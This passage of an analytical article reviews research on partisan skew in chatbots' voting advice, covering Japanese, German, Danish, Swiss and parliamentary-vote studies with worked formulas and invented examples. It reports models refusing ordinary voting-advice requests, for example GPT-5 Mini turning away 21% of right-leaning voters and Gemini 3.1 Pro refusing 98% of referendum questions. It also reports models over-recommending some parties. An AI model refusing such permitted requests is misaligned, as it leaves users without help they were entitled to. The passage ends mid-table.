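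In the control group, three of the five versions recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in 41% to 50% of cases, and none recommended the Communist Party in more than 7.3%. Adding a single left-wing opinion, opposition to amending the constitution, raised the Communist Party's share by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If the voter supported an amendment instead, the LDP's share rose by 50 to 68 points. The voter's gender changed the LDP's share by at most 7 points. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern in a follow-up in March.

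Two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, took equally left-wing positions on the constitution. If an adviser chose among the three at random, each would get a third of these voters. The models' concentration on the Communists is therefore a partisan skew, but it doesn't show a preference for communism, since the models hardly ever recommended the party to voters who gave no opinion. As in the Dutch result, one party on each side took its neighbours' voters, but here the dominant party on the left was smaller than another left-of-centre party, the Centrist Reform Coalition.

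Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which web pages models can read. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper on an open website, while major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' web crawlers. Their data support this only in part. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. But the two Grok versions shifted most toward the Communists on the constitution, and the one without access to posts on X relied mainly on national newspapers. The party's site could still have contributed, since it was that version's second most cited source.

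A chatbot can be biased by answering some voters and refusing others, even when one party clearly fits the voter's views. If it names the Greens to people who want more climate protection, it should also name the closest party to people who want less immigration. Democracy Reporting International's immigration question couldn't test for this bias because it didn't include the policy the voter wanted. The Japanese prompts included the voter's positions, and GPT-5 Mini refused 21% of voters with right-wing opinions and 16% of those with left-wing ones. The refusal rate reached 38% for voters with the right-wing position on foreign workers.

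## Would following the advice bring voters closer to their party?

The Dutch, Hungarian and Japanese tests used invented voters, so there were no real votes to compare with the chatbots' advice. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, studied 6,022 real voters who had told the German Longitudinal Election Study (GLES), an academic survey, how they voted in the February 2025 federal election. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash which party each person should vote for.

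Researchers compared how close the recommended party and the party the voter had chosen were to the voter's views. Political scientists call this closeness congruence. On the three issues in the test, Gemini's advice would have improved congruence for just over half of the voters and reduced it for about 12%. But Gemini also recommended the AfD about one and a half times as often as a simple matching formula did for the same people.

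### What Gemini was told

Survey respondents gave their position from 1 to 11, and its importance to them from 1 to 5, on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and whether climate protection or economic growth should come first. Atkinson and Saproza reversed the tax question so that 1 is the left-wing end of every position scale (more services, easier immigration, climate first) and 11 is the right-wing end.

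Their English prompt explained the scales and asked who should get each respondent's second vote, which goes to a party rather than a local candidate. Gemini had to answer with only one party name per respondent. The prompt didn't include the parties' positions, so Gemini had to supply them itself. The researchers deliberately left out age, gender and education.

It is also unclear whether Gemini was given the party each respondent had voted for. The paper states that Gemini received only policy views and priorities, but its description of the data files also lists each respondent's past vote. If Gemini had that information, it could have repeated the respondent's own choice. It probably didn't do so often, because it named a different party for nearly two thirds of the sample.

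### How to measure congruence

For a voter and a party *j*,

congruence(*j*) = −Σ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|,

summed over the three issues *i*. The voter's position is *x*, the party's position is *z*, and *w* is the importance the voter gives the issue. This is the city-block distance that the Wahl-O-Mat also uses, with a minus sign so that a higher score is better. Perfect agreement gives 0. The lowest possible score is −150, for a voter who finds all three issues very important and is 10 points away from the party on each.

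The party positions come from the 2024 wave of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), which Rovny, Polk and colleagues introduced in a research note. The CHES scales run from 0 to 10, so Atkinson and Saproza shifted them to match the voter survey's 1 to 11. They then calculated each voter's congruence with the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the Greens, the FDP, Die Linke, the AfD and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW). Their benchmark, a proximity model, recommends the party with the highest congruence score. It stands in for the result a VAA would give with the same information.

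Two differences then describe the quality of Gemini's advice:

congruence gained = congruence(recommended party) − congruence(party voted for)

congruence missed = congruence(closest party) − congruence(recommended party)

The first can be negative, but the second can't, because no party scores higher than the closest one.

Here is an invented voter who supported Party C and whom a chatbot advises to choose Party B.

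| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Immigration | 5 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Climate and growth | 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| **Congruence** | | | **−13** | **−22** | **−30** |

Party B's score is −(3 × 2 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 3) = −22. Switching from C to B gains the voter 8 points, but switching to A would have gained 17. The benchmark therefore counts the advice to choose B as a mistake, even though B is a better match than C.

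### Who would have gained

Just over 50% of the respondents would have gained congruence with their party by following Gemini's advice. For just over a third, Gemini named the party they had voted for, so nothing would have changed. Just over 12% would have lost congruence. The average gain was 7.84 points, roughly equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on a single issue of the highest importance.

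Gemini named the same party as the benchmark for 68% of respondents. Picking one of the seven parties at random would match in about 14% of cases, so Gemini clearly used the voters' answers. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole test, Gemini named a different party for 15% of respondents, but each party's overall share hardly changed.

The gain over the actual vote is less impressive than it sounds, because Gemini had only the voters' answers on three issues, and congruence is calculated from those same three. Real voters may have thought about pensions, the war in Ukraine, the candidates for chancellor or which coalition was likely. An adviser who follows the formula exactly can't make anyone worse off by this measure, and improves the result for everyone who voted for any other reason. Atkinson and Saproza recognise this and call the measure "just an initial test". A comparison with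 a crude adviser would have helped, such as one who recommends the AfD to everybody who wants less immigration and the Greens to everybody else. If that adviser also improved congruence for nearly half of the voters, Gemini's result would mean little.

Respondents with the least political interest gained 43% more than those with the most, with age, gender, education, social class and the party they voted for held constant. The least educated gained 32% more than the most educated. Atkinson and Saproza see these larger gains as the main promise of chatbots, because people with little political interest or education rarely use VAAs.

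The less interested voters must have gained more because their votes were further from the closest party, not because Gemini's advice was better for them. Congruence gained and congruence missed always add up to the distance between a person's vote and the closest party, and the amount missed didn't vary significantly with interest or education.

These voters may have known less about the parties, as Atkinson and Saproza suggest, but they may also have answered the survey less carefully. If someone whose real position is 8 ticks 11, the party they voted for looks further away than it is, and advice based on the 11 appears to help them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

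Voters of Die Linke and the BSW had the largest average gains, 9 to 10 points more than comparable CDU/CSU voters. The BSW result needs particular caution. Steiner and Hillen point out in *Who Votes for the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW)?* that the party's mix of left-wing economic and right-wing cultural positions is unusual. Someone who wants that mix, or who chose the party for its foreign policy, could gain congruence by this formula even if the recommended party lacks what drew them to the BSW.

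### Limits of the test

Atkinson and Saproza's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that Gemini can broadly replicate a VAA such as the Wahl-O-Mat. Their test covers three issues and uses expert placements, while the Wahl-O-Mat covers 38 statements and uses the parties' own answers. A chatbot that places parties accurately on immigration might be much less accurate on, say, rent control.

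Expert placements also depend on personal judgement, and a small change in one of them can reverse the benchmark's ranking of two close parties. The 32% of Gemini's recommendations classed as suboptimal therefore probably include near-ties as well as serious mistakes.

The weights are also open to dispute. In the formula, an issue that a voter calls "not important at all" still has a weight of 1, and a 10-point disagreement on it counts as much as a 2-point disagreement on a very important issue. The prompt didn't specify how Gemini should use the importance ratings. If Gemini ignored the unimportant issues, it could recommend a different party from the benchmark's, though many voters would probably find that approach sensible.

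To save time, the researchers submitted the respondents to Gemini in files of 20. Gemini might have applied a cruder rule to a file than it would to a single person, or let one row influence the next. The researchers didn't compare the results with those from individual prompts. It's also unclear how many files they used. The paper reports 354, which would hold 7,080 people, but this matches neither the 6,022 voters nor the 7,337 people who took the survey.

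As in the Dutch test, the profiles are unlike what most voters would type, because few would call themselves an 8 on immigration with an importance of 4. Other companies' models might also behave differently, and Atkinson and Saproza suggest repeating the test with them.

### Where the extra AfD recommendations came from

Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the respondents, while the benchmark recommended it to 19% or 20% (the paper gives both figures). The difference is 9 or 10 percentage points, or roughly 540 to 600 people. Die Linke received under 2% of Gemini's recommendations, compared with 5% of the benchmark's, and Gemini also recommended the BSW less often than the benchmark did.

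The gap between the recommendations and the votes people reported is even wider, since just under 15% said they had voted for the AfD. But the sample seems to contain too few AfD voters, or too few who admit it. The party's share of second votes was 21.0% in Politikpanel Deutschland's *Auswertung PPD Februar 2025* (2025), a University of Freiburg survey. Comparing Gemini with the benchmark avoids most of this problem, because both advised the same people based on the same answers.

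Most of the disagreements were between parties on the same side of politics. The additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people for whom the benchmark had chosen the CDU/CSU or the FDP. On the left, the SPD received most of the voters whom the benchmark had matched with Die Linke. The BSW belongs to neither side, and a sizeable share of its voters went to the AfD. One larger group moved across the centre, from the SPD to the CDU/CSU.

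The Dutch chatbots also tended to recommend a party on the voter's side of politics but not the voter's own party, though Gemini's results were much less extreme. The shares of its recommendations that went to the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens were close to those parties' shares of the reported votes.

### Does Gemini follow a different voting rule?

One possible explanation is that Gemini doesn't choose parties by how close they are to the voter. *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting* (Rabinowitz and Macdonald, 1989) argues that most people have only a general sense of which direction policy should take, which they hold more or less strongly. On this theory, such voters prefer a party that is clearly on their side to a moderate one, even if the moderate party is closer to them on the scale.

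On immigration alone, the invented voter above is at 9, Party A at 8 and Party B at 11. A is 1 point away and B is 2, so A is the better match under the proximity rule. The directional rule measures positions from the neutral midpoint, 6, which puts the voter at +3, A at +2 and B at +5. Multiplying the voter's value by each party's gives 3 × 2 = 6 for A and 3 × 5 = 15 for B, so B is the better match under this rule.

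Merrill and Grofman (1998), in *Conceptualizing voter choice for directional and discounting models of two-candidate spatial competition*, discuss two intermediate rules: a mixture of the two rules above, and a "discounting" rule, under which voters expect a party to move policy only part of the way towards its stated position. If current policy is at 6 and each party would move it halfway to its stated position, A will deliver 7 and B 8.5, so a voter at 9 is closer to what B would do. Merrill and Grofman prove that discounting and the mixture lead to the same choices if current policy is at the neutral point and both use the same factor.

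The table shows which party each rule gives to invented voters who want less immigration.

| Voter's position | Proximity | Discounting by half | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | A | B |
| 8 | A | B | B |
| 9 | A | B | B |
| 10 | B | B | B |
| 11 | B | B | B |

With ten voters at each position, B would get 20 of the 50 under the proximity rule, 40 under discounting and all 50 under the directional rule. If Gemini's advice on immigration even partly followed either of the last two rules, it would move voters who favour moderate restrictions from the CDU/CSU and the FDP to the AfD, which is the shift Atkinson and Saproza found.

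A directional rule does not match Gemini's advice on the left. The rule should also favour Die Linke over the SPD among voters who want higher taxes and more social services, because Die Linke is more clearly on their side, but Gemini favoured the SPD. Directional theory makes an exception for parties that voters consider too extreme, which fall outside a "region of acceptability" and lose support (Lewis and King, 1999, *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*). To fit Gemini's results, that region would have to include the AfD and exclude Die Linke, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

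Atkinson and Saproza mention directional and discounting rules only briefly, among several possible explanations. Another is that the AfD appears more often in Gemini's training data than Die Linke and the BSW, because journalists and academics have written so much about its rise. This could explain why the SPD gained from Die Linke and the AfD from the BSW. It doesn't easily explain the flow from the CDU/CSU to the AfD, because the CDU has led most German governments since 1949 and must also appear often in the training data.

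Gemini may also place the parties differently from the experts. If it placed Party A at 6 on immigration instead of 8, A's congruence with the invented voter would fall from −13 to −23. B would then win with −22 under the ordinary proximity rule. This explanation is plausible because chatbots make errors about party positions.

Finally, Gemini may give some issues more weight than the voter asked for. Suppose the invented voter stood at 10 on immigration and rated its importance at only 3. A would score −14 and B −15, so A would be slightly closer. If Gemini treated the importance as 5, B would be closer, with −17 to A's −18. But extra weight on immigration can't make B the better match for a voter at 9, because A is closer to that voter on immigration.

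Nobody has tested these explanations, but the existing data could narrow them down. If most of the voters whom Gemini moved to the AfD are at 7, 8 or 9 on immigration, extra weight on that issue is unlikely to be the cause. Researchers could also ask Gemini to place the seven parties on the three scales, then rerun the benchmark with those placements to see how much of the excess comes from how Gemini places the parties.

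Researchers could also describe fictional parties by their positions alone and ask Gemini to choose between them. That would remove both the party names and any doubt about where the parties stand, which is an advantage over research on human voters. Lewis and King show that existing surveys can't settle whether people vote by proximity or direction, because the answer depends on untested assumptions, including how to measure where voters think the parties stand. *The proximity and the directional theories of issue voting*, which used American and German data, found that the measurement Rabinowitz and Macdonald prefer tends to favour their directional theory.

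### Advising a voter is different from predicting a vote

An earlier German test found almost the opposite pattern. Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, asked GPT-3.5 how 1,905 respondents to the 2017 election study had voted. For each respondent, they wrote a short first-person text in German and had the model complete the sentence about the vote five times. GPT-3.5 predicted too many non-voters and too many votes for the Greens and Die Linke, and too few votes for the FDP and the AfD.

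The texts contained 13 facts about each respondent, including income, religiosity, views on immigration and inequality, and the party the person generally identified with. GPT-3.5 relied heavily on party identification. This worked for voters who chose the party they identified with, but only about half of the FDP's and AfD's voters did. In the survey data, respondents who wanted to limit immigration were also less likely to vote for the Greens and more likely to vote for the AfD. GPT-3.5 reproduced the pattern for the Greens but not for the AfD.

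Overall, 46% of its predictions were right. A conventional statistical model with the same information got 62% right, but it had an advantage because von der Heyde and colleagues had fitted it to the same votes it was predicting.

A good prediction can differ from good advice. The invented voter above chose Party C, so C is the correct prediction, but the benchmark's advice is A. If a model predicted every vote correctly and offered its predictions as advice, its congruence gain would be zero. So GPT-3.5's tendency to overestimate the Greens and Die Linke doesn't show that it would have recommended them too often.

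Atkinson and Saproza write that Gemini's few recommendations for Die Linke and the BSW fit the earlier finding that models underestimate small parties. But that finding holds only for the FDP and the minor parties in 2017. GPT-3.5 predicted too many votes for Die Linke, whereas Gemini recommended it too rarely. The two tests also differ in the model, the election, the language of the prompt and the facts about each voter, so the switch from predicting votes to recommending parties may not explain the reversal. To find out, researchers would have to ask one model to do both tasks for the same respondents.

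## Does the advice follow the positions the models state as their own?

A model's advice follows its own positions if the parties that match its answers more closely are also the ones it over-recommends more. To check this, researchers need to run two tests on the same model. An own-answer test gives each party's match score, and a voter-profile test gives each party's excess recommendation.

The table compares two invented models that answer a questionnaire identically but advise voters differently. Each of the five parties is the best match for a fifth of the voters, so an unskewed adviser would recommend each party to 20% of them.

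| Party, from left to right | Own match score of both models | Model 1 recommends it to | Excess, in points | Model 2 recommends it to | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 75% | 32% | +12 | 38% | +18 |
| W | 70% | 28% | +8 | 8% | −12 |
| X | 55% | 18% | −2 | 8% | −12 |
| Y | 45% | 14% | −6 | 8% | −12 |
| Z | 30% | 8% | −12 | 38% | +18 |

Model 1's advice follows its own positions. The correlation between match score and excess recommendation is 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, and every 10 points of match score go with about 5 points of excess. Model 2's advice is even more skewed, but the skew has little relation to its positions, with a correlation of −0.12. Its questionnaire answers would lead one to expect that it recommends W too often and Z too rarely, but it does neither. A model could also have political views that don't affect its advice, and recommend each party to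 exactly 20% of the voters.

Researchers should report the size of the excesses as well as the correlation, because a high correlation can mislead when the excesses are tiny. With only five parties, the correlation has to exceed about 0.88 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and parties with similar programmes don't count as fully separate cases. Researchers should also compare the match scores with those that always answering neutrally or always agreeing would produce. Otherwise, a model's habit of agreeing will look like a political position.

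Even a strong correlation between a model's stated positions and its advice wouldn't show that the positions cause the advice. A model trained on far more text about left-wing parties than about others might both state left-wing positions and recommend those parties as a result of that training. Comparing several models on the same voters would give better evidence. If positions affect advice, the models with the most left-wing answers should recommend left-wing parties most often. A stronger test would be to train or instruct one model to state different positions and check whether its advice to the same voters changes.

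### Both tests in Denmark

Stephanie Brandl, Mathias Wessel Tromborg and Frederik Hjorth come closest to this design. They ran both kinds of test in February and March 2026 for CAISA, Denmark's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, on models that included those behind ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. University of Copenhagen summarises the results of their research brief, *Who would ChatGPT vote for and why should we care?*

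To find the models' own positions, the researchers had them respond to statements from Danish candidate tests of 2022 and 2026. They placed the answers on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. In the 2022 test from the news outlet Altinget, all the models were in the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

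For the voter-profile test, the researchers built fictitious voters from the answers that real candidates had given. Candidates don't always agree with their party, so these profiles are more varied than ones copied from a party's official answers, which the Dutch regulator used. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red-Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance, a free-market party on the right. Some models never ranked Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats first, all of them parties on the right.

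In an earlier test from 2024, Haman and Školník had ChatGPT rate the Danish parties with seats in the European Parliament without telling it anything about a voter. The table shows this result alongside the other two. A dash means that the party wasn't on the 2024 list or that the Danish summary doesn't mention it.

| Party | ChatGPT's rating in 2024 (0–10) | Close to the models' own answers, 2026 | Advice to fictitious voters, 2026 |
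|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green Alliance | 5.5 | – | too often |
| The Alternative | – | yes | – |
| Social Democrats | 7.6 | yes | – |
| Moderates | 5.6 | – | too often |
| Venstre | 7.2 | – | never first for some models |
| Conservatives | 6.0 | – | never first for some models |
| Liberal Alliance | – | – | too often |
| Denmark Democrats | – | – | never first for some models |

If the advice followed the models' own answers, the Social Democrats and The Alternative should have gained most, but neither is among the three parties the university names. The Red-Green Alliance fits a left-wing lean, and so does the fact that three right-wing parties never came first with some models. Liberal Alliance doesn't fit, because it wants lower taxes and a smaller state.

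The right as a whole may not have lost any recommendations. Liberal Alliance may only have taken voters from neighbouring parties, as the PVV did in the Dutch test. The university's account gives no percentages, and they would be needed for every party to distinguish a leftward skew from a preference for one party on each side.

The party's size doesn't explain the pattern, because Venstre won more votes than any party except the Social Democrats in 2022. A directional rule, which favours parties that are clearly on the voter's side, would explain the gains of the Red-Green Alliance and Liberal Alliance, whose economic positions are far apart, but not those of the centrist Moderates. The models may also misplace some parties. Brandl points out that most of them learned mainly from English-language texts, and nobody knows how much they know about Danish politics. (Venstre's name, for one,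 is the Danish word for "left".)

ChatGPT's 2024 ratings don't predict the later advice any better. Venstre had the second-highest rating of the eight parties on the list, while the Moderates and the Red-Green Alliance came sixth and seventh. The later advice came from a different model in a different year, but a party that a chatbot rates highly without a description of a voter can evidently do badly when the chatbot is given one.

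The Danish comparison has two weaknesses. A model that answers inconsistently will land near the middle of a two-scale map, so some of the models' closeness to the Social Democrats may reflect inconsistent answers rather than moderate ones. The university also describes the models as a group and doesn't state whether each one took both tests. If one model recommended the Red-Green Alliance too often and another recommended Liberal Alliance too often, each could be following its own answers, and only the pooled result would look like Model 2 in the invented table.

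### German and Dutch results from separate studies

In Germany, the models' voting advice seems to lean the opposite way from their own answers. ChatGPT 4o's answers to the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 election matched Die Linke at 80.7% and the AfD at 26.9%, according to *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*. For the same election, Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini 3 Flash recommended the AfD about one and a half times as often as a proximity model did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke.

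The Dutch results agree with the tests of the models' own answers only on the left. GroenLinks, which matched ChatGPT's own answers best in one early test, is half of the joint list GroenLinks-PvdA, which the chatbots in the regulator's audit recommended far too often. But the chatbots also recommended the right-wing PVV far too often.

These comparisons set one model's own answers against a different model's advice, which can give the wrong result. Suppose a left-leaning model recommends left-wing parties too often, and a right-leaning model recommends right-wing parties too often. Each model's advice follows its own positions, but a researcher who compares the left-leaning model's questionnaire answers with the right-leaning model's advice will conclude that advice runs against stated positions.

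No test so far suggests that Gemini's own answers lean right, so this probably isn't what happened in Germany. But nobody has good questionnaire data for the version that Atkinson and Saproza used. Barmettler gave the Swiss smartvote questionnaire to Gemini 3 Flash, but it refused 25.4% of the questions, just above his limit of 25%, so he left it out.

The difference in dates causes a similar problem. An early version of ChatGPT matched GroenLinks on a questionnaire from 2021, while the 2025 Dutch audit tested other chatbots and included a joint party list that didn't exist in 2021. The Danish study is less detailed, since it gives no percentages, but its two tests at least took place in the same two months and used largely the same model families.

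### From a questionnaire to 48 referendums

If a model's answers to a questionnaire don't predict how it would decide on a concrete proposal, there is less reason to expect them to predict its advice to others. Switzerland is a convenient place to check whether they predict its decisions, because Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year and the parties publish recommendations on nearly all of them.

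Barmettler compared the advice and the stated positions of the large AI companies' main models. He gave the models 67 of the 75 questions in the smartvote questionnaire, leaving out those about dividing up a budget. He then compared each model's answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, who had filled in the questionnaire before their election in 2023. Their parties, from left to right, were the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals (GLP), the centre party Die Mitte, the liberal FDP and the national-conservative SVP.

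On smartvote's scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), with *a* for the model's answer to a question and *b* for the party's,

agreement = 100 × (1 − mean of (*a* − *b*)² / 100²).

Squaring makes small differences cheap and large ones expensive, as these answers to a single question show.

| Model | Party | Difference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | rather yes | 25 | 94% |
| rather yes | rather no | 50 | 75% |
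| yes | rather no | 75 | 44% |
| yes | no | 100 | 0% |

Cautious answers therefore produce fairly high agreement with every party. A respondent who picks "rather yes" or "rather no" at random would agree at 69%, on average, with a party that always answers a firm yes or no. Barmettler notes that the formula may also inflate agreement with the centre parties, whose members tend to give moderate answers. The models nevertheless agreed most with the SP and the Greens, and the ranking was almost the same when he used plain differences instead of squared ones.

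The second part of the test used 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave the models the short German summary from the booklet the government sends voters about each proposal, and told them to answer only "yes" or "no". He measured agreement more simply here, as the share of referendums in which the model voted as the party had recommended, leaving out those on which the party had made no recommendation. One of the nine models he tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the questions. The other eight included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.20.

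For each model, he summarised the pattern in one number, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho, ρ) between the parties' left-right order and their order by agreement. It is −1 if agreement falls with every step to the right and +1 if it rises with every step. These are the values for some possible orders of the six parties.

| Parties by agreement, highest first | ρ |
|---|---|
| SP, Greens, GLP, Die Mitte, FDP, SVP | −1.00 |
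| GLP, SP, Greens, Die Mitte, FDP, SVP | −0.83 |
| Die Mitte, FDP, GLP, Greens, SVP, SP | +0.37 |
| SVP, FDP, Die Mitte, GLP, Greens, SP | +1.00 |

The eight models had an average ρ of −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. A positive ρ can come from a model that agrees most with the centre, as the third row shows, as well as from a right-wing one. The referendum results roughly fit the centrist pattern, since five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte and Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals.

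The models agreed with every party less on the referendums than on the questionnaire, by 37 points for the SP, 33 for the Greens and only 6 for the FDP. They agreed with the SP 4 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

ρ rose for all eight models (p = 0.008, the lowest value this test can produce with eight models). If each model had been equally likely to move either way, all eight would have moved in the same direction in only 2 of 256 cases. But the test measures consistency across models, not across referendums. All eight voted on the same 48 proposals, so if those proposals happened to favour the centre, all eight would shift together. The result is good evidence that these models behave alike on this set of votes, but weaker evidence about how they would behave on another set.

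Barmettler also checked whether the models furthest to the left on the questionnaire voted furthest to the left in the referendums. He measured the referendum positions as agreement with the SP minus agreement with the SVP. He found no significant correlation (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55) and calls the two kinds of position "decoupled".

That word is too strong for eight models. The correlation would have had to reach about 0.74 to be significant, and the data are compatible with anything from roughly −0.8 to +0.6. The models also answered the smartvote questionnaire very similarly. Across all 66 models in that part of the study, positions on the main left-right scale varied less than those of politicians within most single parties. Such small differences on one test can't predict much about results on another. The evidence that the whole group shifted towards the centre is stronger than the evidence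 that individual models' results on the two tests are unrelated.

### What could explain the shift?

Barmettler favours the explanation that models tend to reject change when a proposal is specific and has visible drawbacks. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with the left less often, even if it has not moved to the right. Two models, Grok and Mistral, clearly behaved this way. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates (91% and 94% for Grok, 78% and 88% for Mistral).

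Always voting no can be mistaken for a political leaning. Of the 40 proposals that Barmettler classified, a yes was the progressive choice in 23 and the conservative choice in 17. Someone who rejected all 40 would therefore side with the conservatives on 57.5% of them.

But ρ also rose for the other six models, which approved between 45% and 65% of the proposals in German, so a general dislike of change can't explain the rise for them. Even in Mistral, this dislike may not be a settled trait. Its share of yes votes went from 17% in German to 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, and a settled attitude to reform should vary less between languages. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those as no would bring the 82% down to about 48%.

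The line between an abstract questionnaire and concrete proposals is also less sharp than Barmettler suggests. His own example of a smartvote question, whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, is about as concrete as a referendum question. The smartvote prompts even included arguments for and against, which the short summaries did not. The more important difference might be who chose the questions. Smartvote's editors look for statements that separate the parties, whereas many referendums concern laws that parliament has already passed, usually with votes from the centre. A model that endorses such compromises will agree with the parties that negotiated them. Asking the models smartvote-style questions about the subjects of the 48 referendums would help to separate these explanations.

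Another possible cause is the change from four answers to only yes and no, which can sometimes reverse the order of the parties. Barmettler argues that it can't, and that it only lowers agreement in general. An invented questionnaire with three questions provides a counterexample.

| Question | Model | Left party | Centre party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | rather no | rather yes | no |
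| 3 | rather no | rather yes | no |
| Agreement with four answers | | 83% | 63% |
| Agreement with yes and no only | | 33% | 67% |

With four possible answers, the model is closer to the left party, because "rather no" and "rather yes" are both mild answers and the distance between them is small. With only yes and no, the model and the left party disagree on questions 2 and 3, and the centre party is closer. The change of scale could have had the same effect between smartvote and the referendums, though it would have to explain a swing of 26 points between the SP and Die Mitte. Reducing the smartvote answers to yes and no and recalculating ρ would show how much of the shift comes from the scale. Barmettler says in his list of limitations that he can't fully separate the two effects.

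The models might also remember the results. Newspapers reported all these votes, and GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of 48 cases, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side got no more than 55%, which are hard to guess from a summary. A model that always votes for the winning side agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins. The centre parties usually win more Swiss referendums than the parties at either end, so a model that simply recalled the results would seem to share the politics of the centre. This contradicts Barmettler's argument that even perfect memory couldn't explain the shift, because knowing the outcomes "does not determine which party's Parole a model's vote matches" (a *Parole* is a party's voting recommendation).

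Memory of the vote results can't fully explain DeepSeek's closeness to the centre either. It agreed with Die Mitte on 88% of the votes, but with the majority of voters on only 32 of the 46 it answered (70%).

To check directly whether the models had memorised results, Barmettler compared how often each model matched the outcomes of votes held before and after its release, and found no significant difference. Command A, a model by the Canadian company Cohere, matched 80% of the earlier outcomes and 75% of the later ones. Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% and 62.5%. The check is weak because only eight referendums followed each of these two releases, so a single vote changes the later figure by 12.5 points. GPT-5.4 came out in early 2026, so there were hardly any later votes to use.

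### Thousands of votes in three parliaments

A larger study of concrete votes again suggests that models lean left. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with the parties' votes. They kept only the demand in each motion, removing the title and introductory reasons because these often contain persuasive language. They then told each model to vote for or against, with the option to abstain in the Spanish test.

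In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. In the Netherlands, they voted most often with the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA and Denk, and least often with the PVV and the far-right FVD. In Norway, they agreed most with the far-left Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and least with the Conservatives and the right-wing Progress Party. In Spain, they agreed very little with the conservative People's Party and Vox. Rewording the instructions changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern.

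Chen and colleagues also placed the models on the scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. They fitted a regression that predicts a party's position from its votes, and fed the models' votes into it. When they left out one party at a time, the regression recovered 81% to 97% of the differences between the parties' positions.

The models' positions on the Dutch map don't fit well with how often they agreed with each party. On the cultural scale, which runs from green and libertarian values to traditional and authoritarian ones, the models scored about 5 or 6, near Denk and the Christian Democrats. GroenLinks-PvdA and the Party for the Animals scored 1 or 2, although the models often voted with them. Here too, the models' central position may reflect erratic voting more than moderate views.

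The agreement figures lack a baseline. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing parties do, a model that votes for everything will look left-wing. Chen and colleagues mention that some models strongly favoured one of the two answers, but don't report how an adviser that always votes "for" or always votes "against" would have scored. Anyone could calculate these scores from the parliamentary records.

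#### When a motion carries a party's name

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues added a party's name to the instruction, so that the same motion seemed to come from each party in turn. For each party, they took the share of motions a model supported with the name and subtracted the share it supported without one. If a model backs 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 500 when they are attributed to the PVV, the result is −10 percentage points.

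This test has a built-in baseline because the text of the motion stays the same. Most models were less likely to support a motion when it carried the name of a right-wing party, such as the VVD or the PVV in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway or Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed this effect strongly in all three countries. The boost from left-wing names was smaller and less consistent. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model supported fewer motions when they carried almost any Spanish party's name, so not every negative result is partisan.

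The chatbots in the Dutch audit readily recommended the PVV to voters, even though other models marked down proposals for coming from that party. The chatbots were newer and different models, so the contrast isn't proof, but it fits the German and Danish results, in which how a model judged a party or policy was a poor guide to how it matched voters to parties.

### Can both voting studies be right?

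The Swiss and parliamentary results seem to contradict each other, but they come from very different models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Barmettler used leading models from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models might vote more cautiously, but that change doesn't show in their questionnaire answers. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on smartvote, and the newer model had moved in one direction in six pairs and in the opposite direction in the other six.

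The studies also used different material. A motion in the Dutch parliament often consists of a single request to the government, and Chen and colleagues removed the reasons for it, which left something close to a questionnaire statement. A Swiss referendum summary describes a finished law or constitutional amendment. Barmettler predicts that models will move to the right wherever a proposal comes with explicit trade-offs, and results from motions without their reasons can't refute that prediction.

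Both results could arise solely from how often a model says yes. In a hypothetical parliament, a left-wing opposition party votes for 85% of all motions and a right-wing governing party for 45%. Two models vote at random, one approving 80% of the motions and the other 10%.

| Model without political views | Agreement with the left-wing party | Agreement with the right-wing party |
|---|---|---|
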